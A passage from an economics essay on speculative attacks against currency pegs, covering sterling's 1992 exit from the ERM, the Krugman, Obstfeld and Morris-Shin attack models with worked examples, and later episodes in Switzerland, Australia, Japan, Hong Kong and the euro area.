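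Other evidence favours the larger sum but doesn't settle the matter. France had about $33 billion in currency reserves before the crisis, excluding gold, according to The Independent, so it would have had to borrow to spend $35 billion. This is consistent with Larosière's statement that the Bundesbank had granted large credit lines, and that by November France had repaid all its short-term debt and rebuilt its reserves. Elsewhere in the chapter, Naef says only that each country sold more than $20 billion that month. France may therefore have spent more than Britain or much less.

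The Banque de France made its profit by buying francs when they were cheap and selling them after they had recovered. It sold marks for 71.7 billion francs and later bought them back for 70.6 billion. The profit is approximate because Naef had to assume that each trade took place at the day's closing price, but it was certainly small compared with the British loss.

Germany helped the franc more visibly than it had helped the pound. The Bundesbank said publicly that the franc's exchange rate was correct, and it bought francs before they reached their floor. It could also create marks, which France could not do. The Independent speculated that the Bundesbank might be willing to print as many marks as it took to hold the rate, even at the expense of its target for the German money supply. If traders believed this, the size of French reserves no longer mattered much. But the Bundesbank's fear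 of inflation at home limited its support. On 12 September, after buying lira heavily, it had agreed with the German finance ministry to stop supporting that currency.

Sources disagree on how much Germany supported sterling. Naef finds that the Bundesbank bought pounds only once, on Black Wednesday, for £809 million, or about DM2.2 billion. But Torday (1992), in *Maastricht*, reported that two weeks later the Bundesbank attributed a DM44 billion rise in its reserves largely to supporting sterling, and said that no central bank had ever given a partner currency so much compulsory support. The two figures probably count different things. When sterling was at its floor, the Bank of England could borrow marks from the Bundesbank and use them to buy pounds. The Bundesbank would count these marks as German support, while a record of who bought the pounds would list the purchases as British. Robin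 Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank of England's governor, complained to Schlesinger that the Bundesbank had bought sterling only for Britain's account, which left Britain with the risk.

Schlesinger replied to such complaints that Britain had let the pound sink to its floor, whereas France had stepped in earlier. Leigh-Pemberton more or less conceded the point when the governors of the European Community's central banks met on 10 November. The Committee of Governors (1992) recorded him as saying that higher interest rates "would not have been economically or politically credible" given the state of the British economy. He added that traders had realised France could stand high rates and were convinced that Britain could not. Wim Duisenberg, the head of the Dutch central bank, said that a country in this position could not really stay in the ERM.

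Most British mortgages had variable rates, so a rise in the policy rate soon reached the homeowners whom the government wanted to protect. On a £50,000 loan, a rise of five percentage points adds £2,500 a year in interest. The French government wanted a single European currency for its own sake, and Germany needed France in the project. Britain had joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism mainly to bring down inflation, which was already below 4 per cent by September 1992.

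In their annual report for 1992, the European governors concluded that pegs had survived only where the economy was sound and the authorities were willing to use interest rates. Ireland shows that a country could meet both conditions and still be exposed. Its central bank governor, Maurice Doyle, pointed to a large trade surplus and inflation of 2.8 per cent, yet traders sold the Irish pound heavily after sterling left because they thought the two currencies belonged together. Ireland devalued in January 1993. France's successful defence of the franc did not settle the matter for long either. The franc was attacked again in the summer of 1993, the Bundesbank refused to buy francs at its own risk, and European governments then widened most ERM bands to 15 per cent on either side.

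### Would sterling have survived without the remark?

Naef (2022), in *A small remark with big consequences*, tries to estimate what would have happened if Schlesinger had said nothing. Naef uses a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several series from their own and one another's recent values. The 1992 data cover the pressure index for sterling, the exchange rate between the mark and the dollar, the gap between British and German interest rates, and the pressure on the French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish currencies. Naef deletes the sterling index after 15 September and uses the model to forecast it for the next twelve days. The forecast pressure on the pound is substantial but far lower than the actual pressure, and Naef infers that Britain could have stayed in the ERM.

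The model was fitted to months when sterling's peg held, so it would probably have predicted a fairly ordinary 16 September whatever had set off the run. It can show that the collapse was out of line with what came before, but not which event caused it. The model also uses what happened to the other currencies after 15 September, and some of the pressure on the franc came from sterling's exit. If anything, this makes the forecast too high, which would strengthen Naef's case. A twelve-day forecast is also little guide to October, when Britain would still have faced a recession and German interest rates.

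The timing is better evidence that the remark mattered. The pressure surged in the few hours between the close in London and overnight trading, just as news agencies reported the interview, and Naef found no evidence of any other event in those hours. Some commentators reply that traders already knew what Schlesinger told them. Eichengreen and Naef instead stress the weak dollar, which pushed up the mark and strained the other ERM currencies. These accounts can all be true. The recession and the strong mark explain why traders doubted the peg, and the interview explains why so many of them acted on the same night. Formal models of speculative attacks try to capture this pattern.

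### Did losing improve British policy?

Once Britain no longer had to defend an exchange rate, it could set interest rates to suit its own economy. The policy rate had fallen to 7 per cent by the end of 1992 and 5.25 per cent by February 1994, and the pound fell below DM2.50. Unemployment peaked at just under 3 million at the end of 1992 and then fell almost continuously to about 800,000 in 2004. Underlying inflation, which leaves out mortgage interest, stayed between 1.5 and 3.5 per cent over the same years.

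On 8 October 1992 Lamont set out a new system based on an inflation target. The chancellor still decided the interest rate but now discussed it with the governor at monthly meetings, and the Bank began to publish a quarterly inflation report. In 1997 a new Labour government gave the decision to the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee. Nobody had planned these changes in September 1992. That November Leigh-Pemberton was still telling his fellow governors that Britain meant to rejoin the ERM as soon as possible. A Treasury letter written after the exit, released as *The Exchange Rate* (2005), called devaluation "a blessing in disguise" and also discussed how and when to rejoin.

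Budd calls Britain's membership of the ERM a "political catastrophe" but an "economic triumph", and he gives the peg itself much of the credit. Underlying inflation fell from 9.5 to 4 per cent while Britain was a member, because membership left ministers no choice but to keep interest rates high. On this account, the market did not simply correct a bad policy. Budd argues that staying longer would have destroyed more jobs than the further fall in inflation was worth, and that Britain joined and left at the right times by luck rather than skill.

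In a commentary on Budd's lecture, Derek Scott, an economic adviser to Tony Blair, objects that high interest rates brought inflation down, whatever the reason for them. He adds that those rates had become wrong for Britain long before the exit. Australia and New Zealand also reduced inflation without such a peg. Budd answers that no British government of the time would have kept rates so high if it had been free to cut them, which is plausible but impossible to test.

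The traders were betting that the pound would fall, not judging British monetary policy as a whole. A week later many of them made the same bet against the French franc, whose exchange rate the Bundesbank considered correct. It is unclear whether the pound was overvalued. Budd points out that from 1997 sterling settled at around DM2.95, the central rate at which it had joined the ERM.

The markets ended a commitment that ministers would not end themselves. Whether Britain benefited depended on what ministers did next. In the summer of 1992 Budd told a lunch in the City of London that leaving the ERM would destroy Britain's credibility, and his host replied, "That depends on what replaces it." Britain had something to replace the ERM with because the Bank had never lost its control over sterling interest rates. Inside the ERM, Britain had to use interest rates to hold the exchange rate. The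 defeat removed that constraint, so the government had more influence over jobs and inflation than it had the day before. From 1997 the Bank exercised that influence itself.

### The five questions

Britain used up its own reserves defending the pound. In August and September its net reserves fell from $18 billion to minus $16 billion, which means that it owed more foreign currency than it held. The government hid this with about $12.5 billion from forward swaps, in which it received foreign currency at once and promised to return it later. The published figures showed a fall of only $2 billion. But ERM rules let the Bank of England keep borrowing marks while the pound was at its ERM floor, so the loss of reserves did not by itself force Britain out on the evening of 16 September. To stay in, the government would have had to keep borrowing marks to buy pounds that looked likely to fall in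 value.

The economic harm of defending the pound explains more. Britain had kept its policy rate at 15 per cent for a year from October 1989, when the economy was overheating, but in the recession of 1992 ministers withdrew the same rate before it took effect. Traders had correctly judged that the government would not tolerate it for long.

Britain also acted too late. It joined the ERM without a prior agreement with the Bundesbank, cut its interest rate on the day it joined, and did not raise it under pressure until the final hours. An increase in July or August would have come while some traders still thought the peg would last, although in a recession it might also have convinced them that it could not. The delay in leaving the ERM on the final day is harder to defend, because each further hour of membership added to the loss once the government had decided not to keep interest rates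 at 15 per cent.

Ministers misread the market, although Treasury officials had warned in their 1985 paper that intervention "would be of very limited use" if sterling came under pressure in the ERM, and that interest rates might have to rise "very vigorously indeed". Nigel Lawson, then chancellor, called the analysis flawed and expected membership to raise confidence in the pound. On the day before Black Wednesday, Downing Street put the chance of a realignment at zero.

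Sterling fell below its floor overnight where no central bank was buying, but the market otherwise hardly bypassed the Bank. When London opened, sellers went to the Bank because it offered the best price. They needed its promise to buy at DM2.7780 because, without a buyer at that price, they could not have sold so many pounds before the fall.

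## Three models of an attack on a currency peg

Sterling's problems built up over two years, but most of the selling that broke its peg came in a single day. Economists call this a speculative attack, meaning mass selling of a pegged currency by people who expect the peg to break. In the oldest model, the central bank runs out of foreign reserves. In one later model, the government could continue the defence but may not want to, and in the other, traders have to guess what other traders will do.

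### Reserves that run down

Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, starts from a pattern common to many crises, in which a central bank's reserves shrink slowly until traders buy all that is left in one rush, well before the reserves would otherwise have run out. Flood and Garber (1991), in *Los regimenes de tipo de cambio que se colapsan*, the Spanish translation of a 1984 paper, reduce the explanation of this pattern to a few linear equations.

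Suppose a government covers its budget deficit by having the central bank create money. This adds to domestic credit, *D*, which grows by *m* each period. The money stock, *M*, is the sum of *D* and the foreign reserves, *R*. While the peg holds, people want a constant amount of money, so they exchange the extra for foreign currency, and the reserves fall by *m* each period. The central bank defends the peg until its reserves run out, then lets the currency float. Traders know all this in advance.

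Once the currency floats, it steadily loses value. Interest rates rise to make up for the loss, and people want to hold less money. If *S* is the price of foreign currency, and the units are chosen to keep the equation simple, the demand for money is:

*M* = *S* − *a* × (the rise in *S* each period)

Here *a* is the sensitivity of money demand to the interest rate. After a collapse the reserves are zero, so *M* equals *D*, and both *D* and *S* rise by *m* each period. The price of foreign currency just after a collapse would therefore be:

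*S* = *D* + *am*

If this price is below the peg, traders who buy up the reserves lose money, because the foreign currency is worth less after the collapse than they paid for it. If it is above the peg, they make an instant profit, and each of them tries to buy before the others do. The attack therefore comes at the moment when the two prices are equal. The pegged price equals the initial money stock, *D*<sub>0</sub> + *R*, where *R* now stands for the initial reserves. If the attack comes at time *T*, then *D*<sub>0</sub> + *mT* + *am* = *D*<sub>0</sub> + *R*, which gives:

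*T* = *R*/*m* − *a*

The reserves left at that moment are *R* − *mT*, or *am*.

Suppose a country has domestic credit of 80 and reserves of 20, so that the pegged price is 100, and that *m* is 2 and *a* is 3. Without an attack, the reserves would last ten periods. After five periods, domestic credit is 90 and a collapse would leave foreign currency worth 96, so anyone who had just bought it for 100 would lose 4. After ten periods it would be worth 106, but nobody would wait that long, because others would take the profit first. The attack comes after seven periods, when domestic credit is 94 and foreign currency would be worth 100 after a collapse, the same as the pegged price. Traders then take the last 6 of the reserves at once, which is the amount of money people no longer want to hold when the currency starts to lose value.

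If the country starts with reserves of 40 and domestic credit of 60, the attack comes after 17 periods instead of 7, and traders again take the last 6 of the reserves at once. Larger reserves delay the peg's collapse but don't prevent it, because the government is still creating money. The formula does not include traders' wealth.

Flood and Garber show that a peg can fall even after a country has stopped creating money, if traders expect a bubble in which the floating currency drops only because everyone expects it to keep dropping. Larger reserves can protect such a country. With domestic credit fixed at 80, foreign currency would be worth 80 after a collapse without a bubble, and a bubble would have to add more than 20 to make an attack profitable. With reserves of 40, it would have to add more than 40.

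The model also assumes that the money stock shrinks when traders buy the reserves. *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes* (Flood, Garber and Kramer, 1995) points out that central banks usually prevent this by replacing the money. In the example, the money stock would then stay at 100, and foreign currency would be worth 106 after a collapse on any date. Traders would attack on the first day, however large the reserves, so the model cannot explain why such a peg ever lasted.

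### A peg the government could keep

Maurice Obstfeld showed in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1984) that people's expectations can break even a peg that could last for ever. Suppose the government is not creating money now, but everyone believes it would start creating 2 per period if the peg collapsed. With domestic credit at 97 and reserves at 3, foreign currency would be worth 103 after a collapse, so an attack would be profitable. If nobody attacks, the peg survives indefinitely.

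In later models, the government decides whether to keep the peg. *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld, 1995) describes one in which high unemployment gives the government a reason to devalue, but breaking its promise would lose it credibility. Once traders expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest rates, which make the peg more painful to keep. Trade unions may also demand higher wages, which make exports less competitive and strengthen the case for devaluing.

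Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, condenses models of this kind into a single comparison. With the weights in his formula set to one, keeping the peg costs the government (*g* + *x*)². Here *g* is the percentage by which it would like to devalue if it had made no promise, and *x* is the devaluation that traders expect. If they expect the peg to hold, *x* is zero. If they expect it to break, *x* equals *g*, because a government that has broken its promise may as well move to the rate it prefers. Suppose that breaking the promise costs 10:

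| Devaluation the government would like (*g*) | Cost of keeping the peg if traders expect it to hold | Cost of keeping the peg if traders expect it to break | Cost of giving it up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 | 4 | 10 | The peg holds |
| 2 per cent | 4 | 16 | 10 | The peg holds or breaks, as traders expect |
| 4 per cent | 16 | 64 | 10 | The peg breaks |

In the 2 per cent case, traders who trust the peg keep their money in the currency. Keeping the peg then costs the government 4, while abandoning it would cost 10, so the government keeps it. If traders expect a devaluation, they sell, the cost of keeping the peg rises to 16, and the government abandons it. Traders are right either way. The sale is a self-fulfilling attack, because the government would have kept the peg if traders had not expected it to break.

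This comparison depends heavily on the government's resolve and not at all on its reserves. If breaking the promise cost the government 20 instead of 10, it would keep the peg in the 2 per cent case even under attack.

Traders still need enough money between them to start a crisis. Chamley (2012) compares the game in one of Obstfeld's papers to a stag hunt, in which hunters can bring down the stag only if they work together. Traders' combined funds are much larger than the central bank's, but each trader will attack only if they believe the others will too.

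One very large trader might solve this problem for the others. Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues note the common view that such traders have a disproportionate influence on crises. Krugman doubts that even George Soros could sell enough of a currency to raise a country's interest rates by much. But if other traders believe that sales by Soros start crises, they will sell when they hear that he is selling. Obstfeld replies that a trader with this power would be tempted to mislead the others for profit, so they would have good reason to be wary.

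Krugman's main objection is that self-fulfilling attacks are less likely when a country's position is visibly getting worse. In the example, an attack can succeed once *g* reaches about 1.6 per cent, and the peg is certain to break at about 3.2 per cent. Suppose everyone knows that *g* will rise by 0.1 each month. Traders foresee the certain collapse a month ahead and sell, so the peg breaks a month early. They can foresee that too, so they sell earlier still, and so on back to 1.6 per cent. The attack then comes as soon as it can succeed, as in Krugman's 1979 model. If *g* is as likely to fall as to rise, the reasoning works back only to about 2.1 per cent, and self-fulfilling attacks remain possible between 1.6 and 2.1.

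In a comment published with Krugman's paper, Timothy Kehoe objects that a collapse that is certain tomorrow need not cause one today. For example, if unions set wages each morning according to the exchange rate they expect that afternoon, the harm comes from expectations about the same day, not about later ones. Kehoe finds that in a model with both kinds of expectation, worsening conditions shrink the range of self-fulfilling attacks but do not eliminate it.

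### When traders know slightly different things

Obstfeld's model does not explain why traders come to expect one outcome rather than the other. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin (1998) trace this gap to the assumption that all traders know exactly how strong the peg is and know that the others know too. They instead use a global game, in which each trader sees a slightly different signal of the peg's strength and must guess what the others will do.

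In a simple version, a peg's strength, *θ*, is the share of traders who would have to sell to make the government abandon the peg. If *θ* is zero or below, the peg falls even if nobody sells. Each trader sees an estimate of *θ* that may be up to 0.01 too high or too low, then decides whether to sell. Selling costs *t* whether or not the peg falls. If it falls, each seller gains *G*, which is larger for weaker pegs.

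A trader who sees a figure of −0.02 knows that the peg will fall, and sells. A trader who sees a slightly higher figure knows that many others have probably seen lower ones and will sell, so this trader sells too. The same reasoning applies to traders who see successively higher figures, until the chance of success is too small to justify the cost of selling. Traders who see a very strong peg hold on to the currency because the gain from selling could not cover the cost, and similar reasoning works downwards from them. Morris and Shin prove that the two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold, and that the government abandons the peg only below it.

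A trader whose figure is exactly at the threshold has no idea how many others have seen lower figures, so every share from zero to 100 per cent is equally likely. If a share *s* must sell to break the peg, the chance that enough of them will is 1 − *s*. As the errors in the signals shrink towards zero, the threshold is the strength at which the expected gain equals the cost:

(1 − *s*) × *G* = *t*

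If the gain is 20 × (1 − *θ*) per cent and selling costs 1.8 per cent, the threshold is 0.7. The gain there is 6 per cent and the chance of success is 0.3, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 per cent, which equals the cost of selling. A peg with a strength of 0.6 would survive if fewer than 60 per cent of traders sold, but nearly all of them sell.

If traders have twice as much money, half the share of them is enough to break the same peg, so *s* is *θ*/2. The threshold then changes as follows:

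| Cost of selling | Threshold in the original market | Threshold in a market twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 per cent | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 1.8 per cent | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 5 per cent | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A larger market therefore endangers stronger pegs, and a higher cost of selling protects weaker ones. But if selling costs 1.8 per cent, a peg stronger than 0.91 is safe in a market of any size, because the gain from breaking it would be less than the cost of selling.

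Morris and Shin originally concluded that the size of the market hardly matters when traders have precise information. In their formula, the gain at the threshold is always twice the cost. In a comment also titled *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Heinemann (2000) found a mistake in their proof. The formula is right only when exactly half the traders must sell to break the peg. The equation above is Heinemann's correction. It implies that capital controls can help even when everyone is well informed, because they raise the share of traders needed for an attack to succeed.

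The model offers one explanation of how Helmut Schlesinger's remark could have set off the run on sterling. Morris and Shin suggest that news such as a Bundesbank statement can start a crisis just by making traders less sure how others see the peg, even if no trader learns anything about the economy from it.

They therefore recommend prominent public announcements, which let every trader see that the others have heard the same thing. They think the American rescue package for Mexico in 1995 worked more because it was so public than because it was so large. But publicity can also help attackers. In Chamley's model, a central bank may save a peg by trading in secret, which makes it harder for traders to see what others are doing. The Bank of England's open purchases on Black Wednesday may have shown traders how much others were selling.

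The single threshold depends on traders relying mainly on their own information. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) adapt the model to markets with AI investors and note that more than one outcome becomes possible again if public information is precise enough.

### The dispute over 1992

Krugman's 1979 model does not fit sterling well. Britain did not lose its reserves through years of creating money to cover a deficit, and it could have kept borrowing marks on the evening it left the ERM. By 1996 Krugman accepted that governments weigh a peg against their other aims, as Obstfeld had argued. The remaining dispute was whether the attacks of 1992 and 1993 broke pegs that could have lasted.

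Barry Eichengreen, Andrew Rose and Charles Wyplosz argued in 1995 that self-fulfilling attacks make pegs unworkable where capital moves freely, so a country that does not want to float its currency has to join a monetary union or impose capital controls. Krugman draws three findings from their study. Many crises, especially those in the ERM, came without the large deficits or rapid credit growth of the older model. Governments did not measurably loosen their policies in the two years after these crises. Markets also gave little warning, since interest rates in the countries under attack did not begin to rise relative to Germany's until the summer of 1992.

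Krugman thinks none of this shows that the attacks were self-fulfilling. The first finding shows only that governments had other reasons to devalue. The second is hard for both sides to explain, because a self-fulfilling attack also works by making a government change its policy. Britain, at least, clearly did loosen its policy. On the third, traders who knew that a peg was open to sudden attack should have demanded extra interest in advance, even if the attack might never come. Flood and Garber's model also predicts a warning. When credit grows by random amounts, so nobody knows the date of the collapse, the currency's forward price falls further below the peg as the danger of collapse grows.

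Krugman argues that the attacks had obvious causes. Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Sweden were all in recession with falling inflation, and would have benefited from lower interest rates. Germany's high rates ruled this out inside the ERM, and several economists had predicted the ERM's break-up. Krugman suspects that traders were short-sighted, and admits that this is a problem for his own theory too. In his comment on the paper, Obstfeld asks how short-sighted traders could reason backwards from a collapse many months away.

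Obstfeld also calls the choice between justified and self-fulfilling attacks a "false dichotomy". He agrees that a weak economy makes a peg vulnerable, but denies that this made every collapse inevitable. His best evidence is the French franc. After European governments widened its trading band in August 1993, France could have let it fall a long way, but by 1995 the franc had lost little against the mark. Belgium, which had as much public debt as Italy, was not seriously attacked until 1993 and also kept roughly its old exchange rate.

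The franc is a stronger case of a self-fulfilling attack than the pound. The French government made little use of its new freedom to devalue, whereas Britain cut interest rates quickly and let sterling fall. But Britain's behaviour does not prove that its exit was inevitable, because a government that gives up its peg in Obstfeld's model also moves to the policy it prefers. Krugman wrote in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (1999) that both kinds of model had considerable relevance to particular crises of the 1990s.

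Obstfeld's model supports the view that defending sterling did too much harm, because the government in it gives up once the defence hurts more than devaluing would. Krugman's 1979 model comes closest to Naef's picture of a central bank overpowered by the market, because its central bank defends the peg until its reserves run out. But the government's own money creation causes that defeat, and small traders would defeat the central bank as surely as large ones.

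Morris and Shin's model, as Heinemann corrected it, better supports the claim that the market was too big, because a larger market can break a peg that would have survived in a smaller one. When traders have more money, a smaller share of them can force the government to abandon the peg by making the defence cost more than it will accept.

Peter Garber defends the older model in another comment on Krugman's paper. He argues that traders in 1992 were testing how much the Bundesbank would lend to its partners, which was the true limit on the partners' reserves. Traders learned more about this limit from attacking the lira and the pound, then tested it again with the franc. This explains the order of the attacks well and brings back the idea of a central bank running out of reserves. But the Bundesbank could always create more marks, so even this limit depended on how much inflation and loss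 it would risk.

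## Central banks that held, and central banks that stopped with means to spare

On 15 January 2015 the Swiss National Bank (SNB) abandoned its promise to keep the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, after more than three years. It had the means to continue, because the pressure came from investors who wanted francs, which the SNB can create and so could not run out of. Krugman's 1979 model, in which a peg lasts until the reserves are gone, therefore cannot explain why the SNB stopped.

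### The Swiss floor

In the summer of 2011 Europe's debt crisis drove investors into francs, and the currency's rise threatened Swiss exporters. The SNB had bought about 200 billion francs' worth of foreign currency since late 2008, with little lasting effect. On 6 September it announced the floor and said it would buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities". The franc immediately lost about 8 per cent of its value, according to Fox Business' *SNB draws line in the sand to weaken franc*. The promise probably worked better than the earlier purchases because traders now knew the price at which the SNB would sell francs and had no reason to pay more.

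The SNB had to buy a lot of foreign currency in 2012, then hardly any until the end of 2014. Its vice chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, put its holdings at 220 billion francs in August 2011 and 490 billion, about 75 per cent of Switzerland's annual output, at the end of 2014 (*Swiss monetary policy facts... and fiction*, 2015).

The pressure returned when traders began to expect the ECB to loosen policy further, which weakened the euro. In December 2014 the SNB announced a charge of 0.25 per cent a year on settlement balances, to make francs less attractive. It bought 86.1 billion francs' worth of foreign currency in 2015, and according to its annual report, quoted by FXStreet, it made "the vast majority" of the purchases in January.

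The SNB's explanation for giving up the floor changed over the following months. At the press conference on 15 January, its chairman, Thomas Jordan, said that the franc was less overvalued than before and that the floor was "no longer justified" (*The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*, 2015). In April he went further, telling shareholders in a speech, *The Swiss National Bank's monetary policy* (2015), that the floor had become unsustainable. Holding it would have required permanent purchases on a rapidly growing scale, he said, and the SNB's balance sheet might have reached several times Swiss GDP.

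Danthine explained why that would matter to a bank that can print francs. If inflation returned, the SNB would have to absorb the francs it had created, and no central bank had done this with a balance sheet several times the size of its economy. Each expansion also left less room for the next one. The SNB was also exposed to the euro, because a bank that holds €400 billion loses 40 billion francs when the euro falls by 0.1 francs. According to Swissinfo, the SNB reported a provisional loss of 23 billion francs for 2015, including 20 billion on foreign currency.

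Later events cast some doubt on these fears and show that the Swiss National Bank was not near any financial limit in early 2015. Its *Annual Report 2022* shows a balance sheet of 1,057 billion francs at the end of 2021, about two-thirds larger than at the end of 2015. The bank lost 132 billion francs in 2022, but it still had 66 billion in equity and went on setting interest rates as before.

But after 2015 the SNB chose how much foreign currency to buy. Under the floor it had to buy whatever traders sold it, because a central bank that fixes a price must accept any quantity at that price. If traders had kept selling it 80 billion francs' worth of foreign currency a month, its holdings would have passed a trillion francs in seven months and continued to grow.

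Anyone who bought francs at the floor had little to lose and much to gain, like the sellers of sterling in 1992. Danthine said the SNB therefore could not give any warning. Jordan later argued that the surprise had avoided an "enormous" speculative attack (Central Banking, *Shock end to euro floor avoided ‘enormous’ speculative attack, says SNB’s Jordan*). But it also made the franc jump suddenly, which hurt Swiss companies. The SNB cut its 2015 growth forecast from about 2 per cent to just under 1 per cent, and expected prices to fall by 1.1 per cent.

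### Yield targets in Australia and Japan

The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) gave up a promise that had cost it far less. On 19 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, it set a target of about 0.25 per cent for the yield on three-year government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so the yield falls when the price rises. The RBA could push the price up by buying bonds with Australian dollars it created. It wanted to make three-year loans cheap and convince people that its policy rate would stay low for years. In November 2020 it lowered both the policy rate and the yield target to 0.10 per cent.

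When the Reserve Bank of Australia announced its yield target, the yield fell by 0.24 percentage points that day. For long periods afterward, the bank did not have to buy any bonds to maintain the target. Its *Review of the Yield Target* reports that the bank bought A$36 billion of bonds for the target, a tenth of the A$361 billion it bought under all its pandemic policies.

In early 2021 some traders bet that the target would not last. They borrowed the target bonds and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. The RBA owned many of these bonds and lent them out, so it could make the bet more expensive by raising its lending fee, which it took from 0.25 per cent a year to as much as 1 per cent. It also bought A$7 billion of bonds, and the yield settled back near the target.

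The target collapsed that October. On the 22nd the RBA bought A$1 billion of the target bond and got the yield down to 0.13 per cent. Five days later, new figures showed inflation at 3 per cent, and traders became more confident that the policy rate would rise well before 2024. The RBA normally announced bond purchases at 11:15 am. When it announced none on Thursday or Friday, traders concluded that the target was finished, and the yield rose from 0.24 to 0.77 per cent in two days. The bond had about two and a half years left, so anyone who had sold A$100 million of it on Thursday morning was about A$1.3 million ahead by Friday evening. On 2 November the RBA's board dropped the target.

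The RBA could have kept its yield target, since it owned about 60 per cent of the target bond and could have offered to buy the rest at a fixed price. But Australian banks base their fixed-rate loans on swap rates, the rates at which traders exchange fixed for variable interest payments, and these had already risen. When the target ended, the bond's yield jumped while three-year swap rates hardly moved, so the target could no longer have been holding them down. This is a small example of what Friedman called decoupling, in which a central bank controls a rate that no longer affects anyone's borrowing.

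Keeping the three-year yield target at 0.10 per cent would also have made sense only if the policy rate was going to stay near that level. With inflation rising, the RBA needed to be free to raise the rate, and it did so in May 2022. The direct financial cost was modest, at an estimated A$1 billion to A$2 billion. The RBA had more regret about how it exited, which it called "disorderly". In July 2021 its staff had discussed ending the target, and for much of that September the yield was close to 0.01 per cent, so the RBA could have withdrawn then without disrupting the market.

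The Bank of Japan left a similar policy in stages. From 2016 it held the yield on ten-year government bonds near zero, at times by offering to buy any amount at a fixed yield. It raised the ceiling to 0.5 per cent in December 2022 and in effect to 1 per cent in July 2023, then that October made the 1 per cent ceiling a loose reference point. When it ended the policy in March 2024, the yield was below 1 per cent and barely moved. But each step had encouraged traders to bet on the next, and between steps the bank had to buy huge quantities of bonds to defend the ceiling. By the end it owned about half of all Japanese government bonds.

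### Hong Kong buys its own stock market

In 1998 Hong Kong faced the harder task of keeping its currency from falling. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which acts as its central bank, kept the Hong Kong dollar at about 7.8 to the US dollar through a currency board, a strict peg in which foreign reserves must back any money the authority issues. When investors sell Hong Kong dollars, the HKMA buys them, the balances that banks hold with it shrink, and interest rates rise automatically. During an attack in October 1997 the overnight rate briefly reached almost 300 per cent, and the selling subsided.

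Because the defence was automatic, speculators could plan around it. Norman Chan, who ran the HKMA's response, describes their method in the HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019). In the quiet months before the attack, they borrowed about HK$30 billion so that a jump in interest rates would do them little harm. They also sold futures on the Hang Seng share index. Then they sold Hong Kong dollars. If interest rates rose to protect the peg, share prices would fall and the futures would make money. The HKMA called this the "double play".

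According to The Independent, Joseph Yam, then head of the HKMA, estimated that the funds held 80,000 futures contracts and would make HK$4 billion for every 1,000 points the index lost. Chan believed they wanted to push the index down to 4,000. A fall to that level from about 6,600 in mid-August would have earned them more than HK$10 billion, while a year's interest on HK$30 billion at 10 per cent would have cost HK$3 billion. These estimates come from officials who fought the funds and had reason to portray the attack as a deliberate plot.

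The HKMA first kept interest rates from jumping. As speculators sold Hong Kong dollars, it used foreign reserves to buy them for the government's ordinary spending. This absorbed the sales without draining the banks' settlement balances, and the overnight rate stayed at 6 to 7 per cent, according to *Monetary Stability*, part of the HKMA's annual report for 1998.

On Friday 14 August, the government's Financial Services Bureau invited the heads of the three largest stockbrokers to breakfast. They were surprised to find only Chan there. Chan asked them to switch off their phones and told them to open trading accounts that day for the HKMA, which had never owned shares before. According to a second article by Chan, also titled *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019), the HKMA spent HK$118 billion over ten trading days on shares in the 33 companies in the index. This was about 18 per cent of the Exchange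 Fund, the government fund that backs the currency. On the last day, 28 August, investors sold a record HK$79 billion of shares, and the HKMA bought nearly all of them. The index closed at 7,830, 18 per cent higher than when the buying began.

Hong Kong could afford its share purchases. It held US$92.1 billion in foreign currency at the end of August, the third-largest stock in the world, according to the HKMA (1998). That was only US$4.4 billion less than in July, although payment for the shares it bought on the 28th was not due until September. China's premier had publicly offered to use China's reserves to help. Donald Tsang, Hong Kong's financial secretary, thought the only alternatives were capital controls or giving up the peg, according to the South China Morning Post's *Take the praise for boldness*.

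Central banks usually defend a peg by making the currency more expensive to sell. The HKMA instead reduced sellers' potential gains by buying the shares whose fall would have funded the attack. In Morris and Shin's model, a smaller potential gain also limits attacks to weaker pegs.

It is harder to say how much the HKMA contributed to the victory. When it stopped buying, speculators still held more than 100,000 futures contracts, and Chan feared they would return. But Russia had defaulted on its debts on 17 August, and the hedge funds had lost heavily on Russian bonds. Their banks withdrew credit, and most of the funds had closed their positions in Hong Kong by the end of October. The HKMA may have needed only to survive until its opponents ran short of money, but it could not have known this in advance.

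The operation became very profitable as share prices recovered. By late 2002 the Exchange Fund had sold shares for HK$140.4 billion, received HK$24.6 billion in dividends and other income, and still held shares worth HK$51.3 billion. In September 1998 the HKMA also changed the system that the speculators had exploited. It let banks borrow Hong Kong dollars more easily against safe collateral, so that a modest outflow would no longer raise interest rates sharply.

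### The European Central Bank's unused promise

In 2012 the ECB calmed a much larger market with a bond-buying programme under which it never bought a bond. Investors were demanding high interest from Spain and Italy, partly because they feared that the euro would break up and that these countries would repay them in weaker currencies. On 26 July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised that the bank would, within its mandate, do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro" (*Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, 2012). Journalists often left out the condition about the mandate, according to DW's *ECB policy u-turn* (2013).

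The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) turned the promise into a programme on 6 September. The ECB would buy government bonds from investors, mainly bonds with one to three years left to run, and set no limit in advance on the amount. The government concerned first had to accept the conditions of a European rescue programme, and the ECB could stop buying if the government broke them. The ECB also agreed to take the same losses as other creditors if a government defaulted. Without that commitment, private investors might have sold their bonds for fear that the ECB would be paid first.

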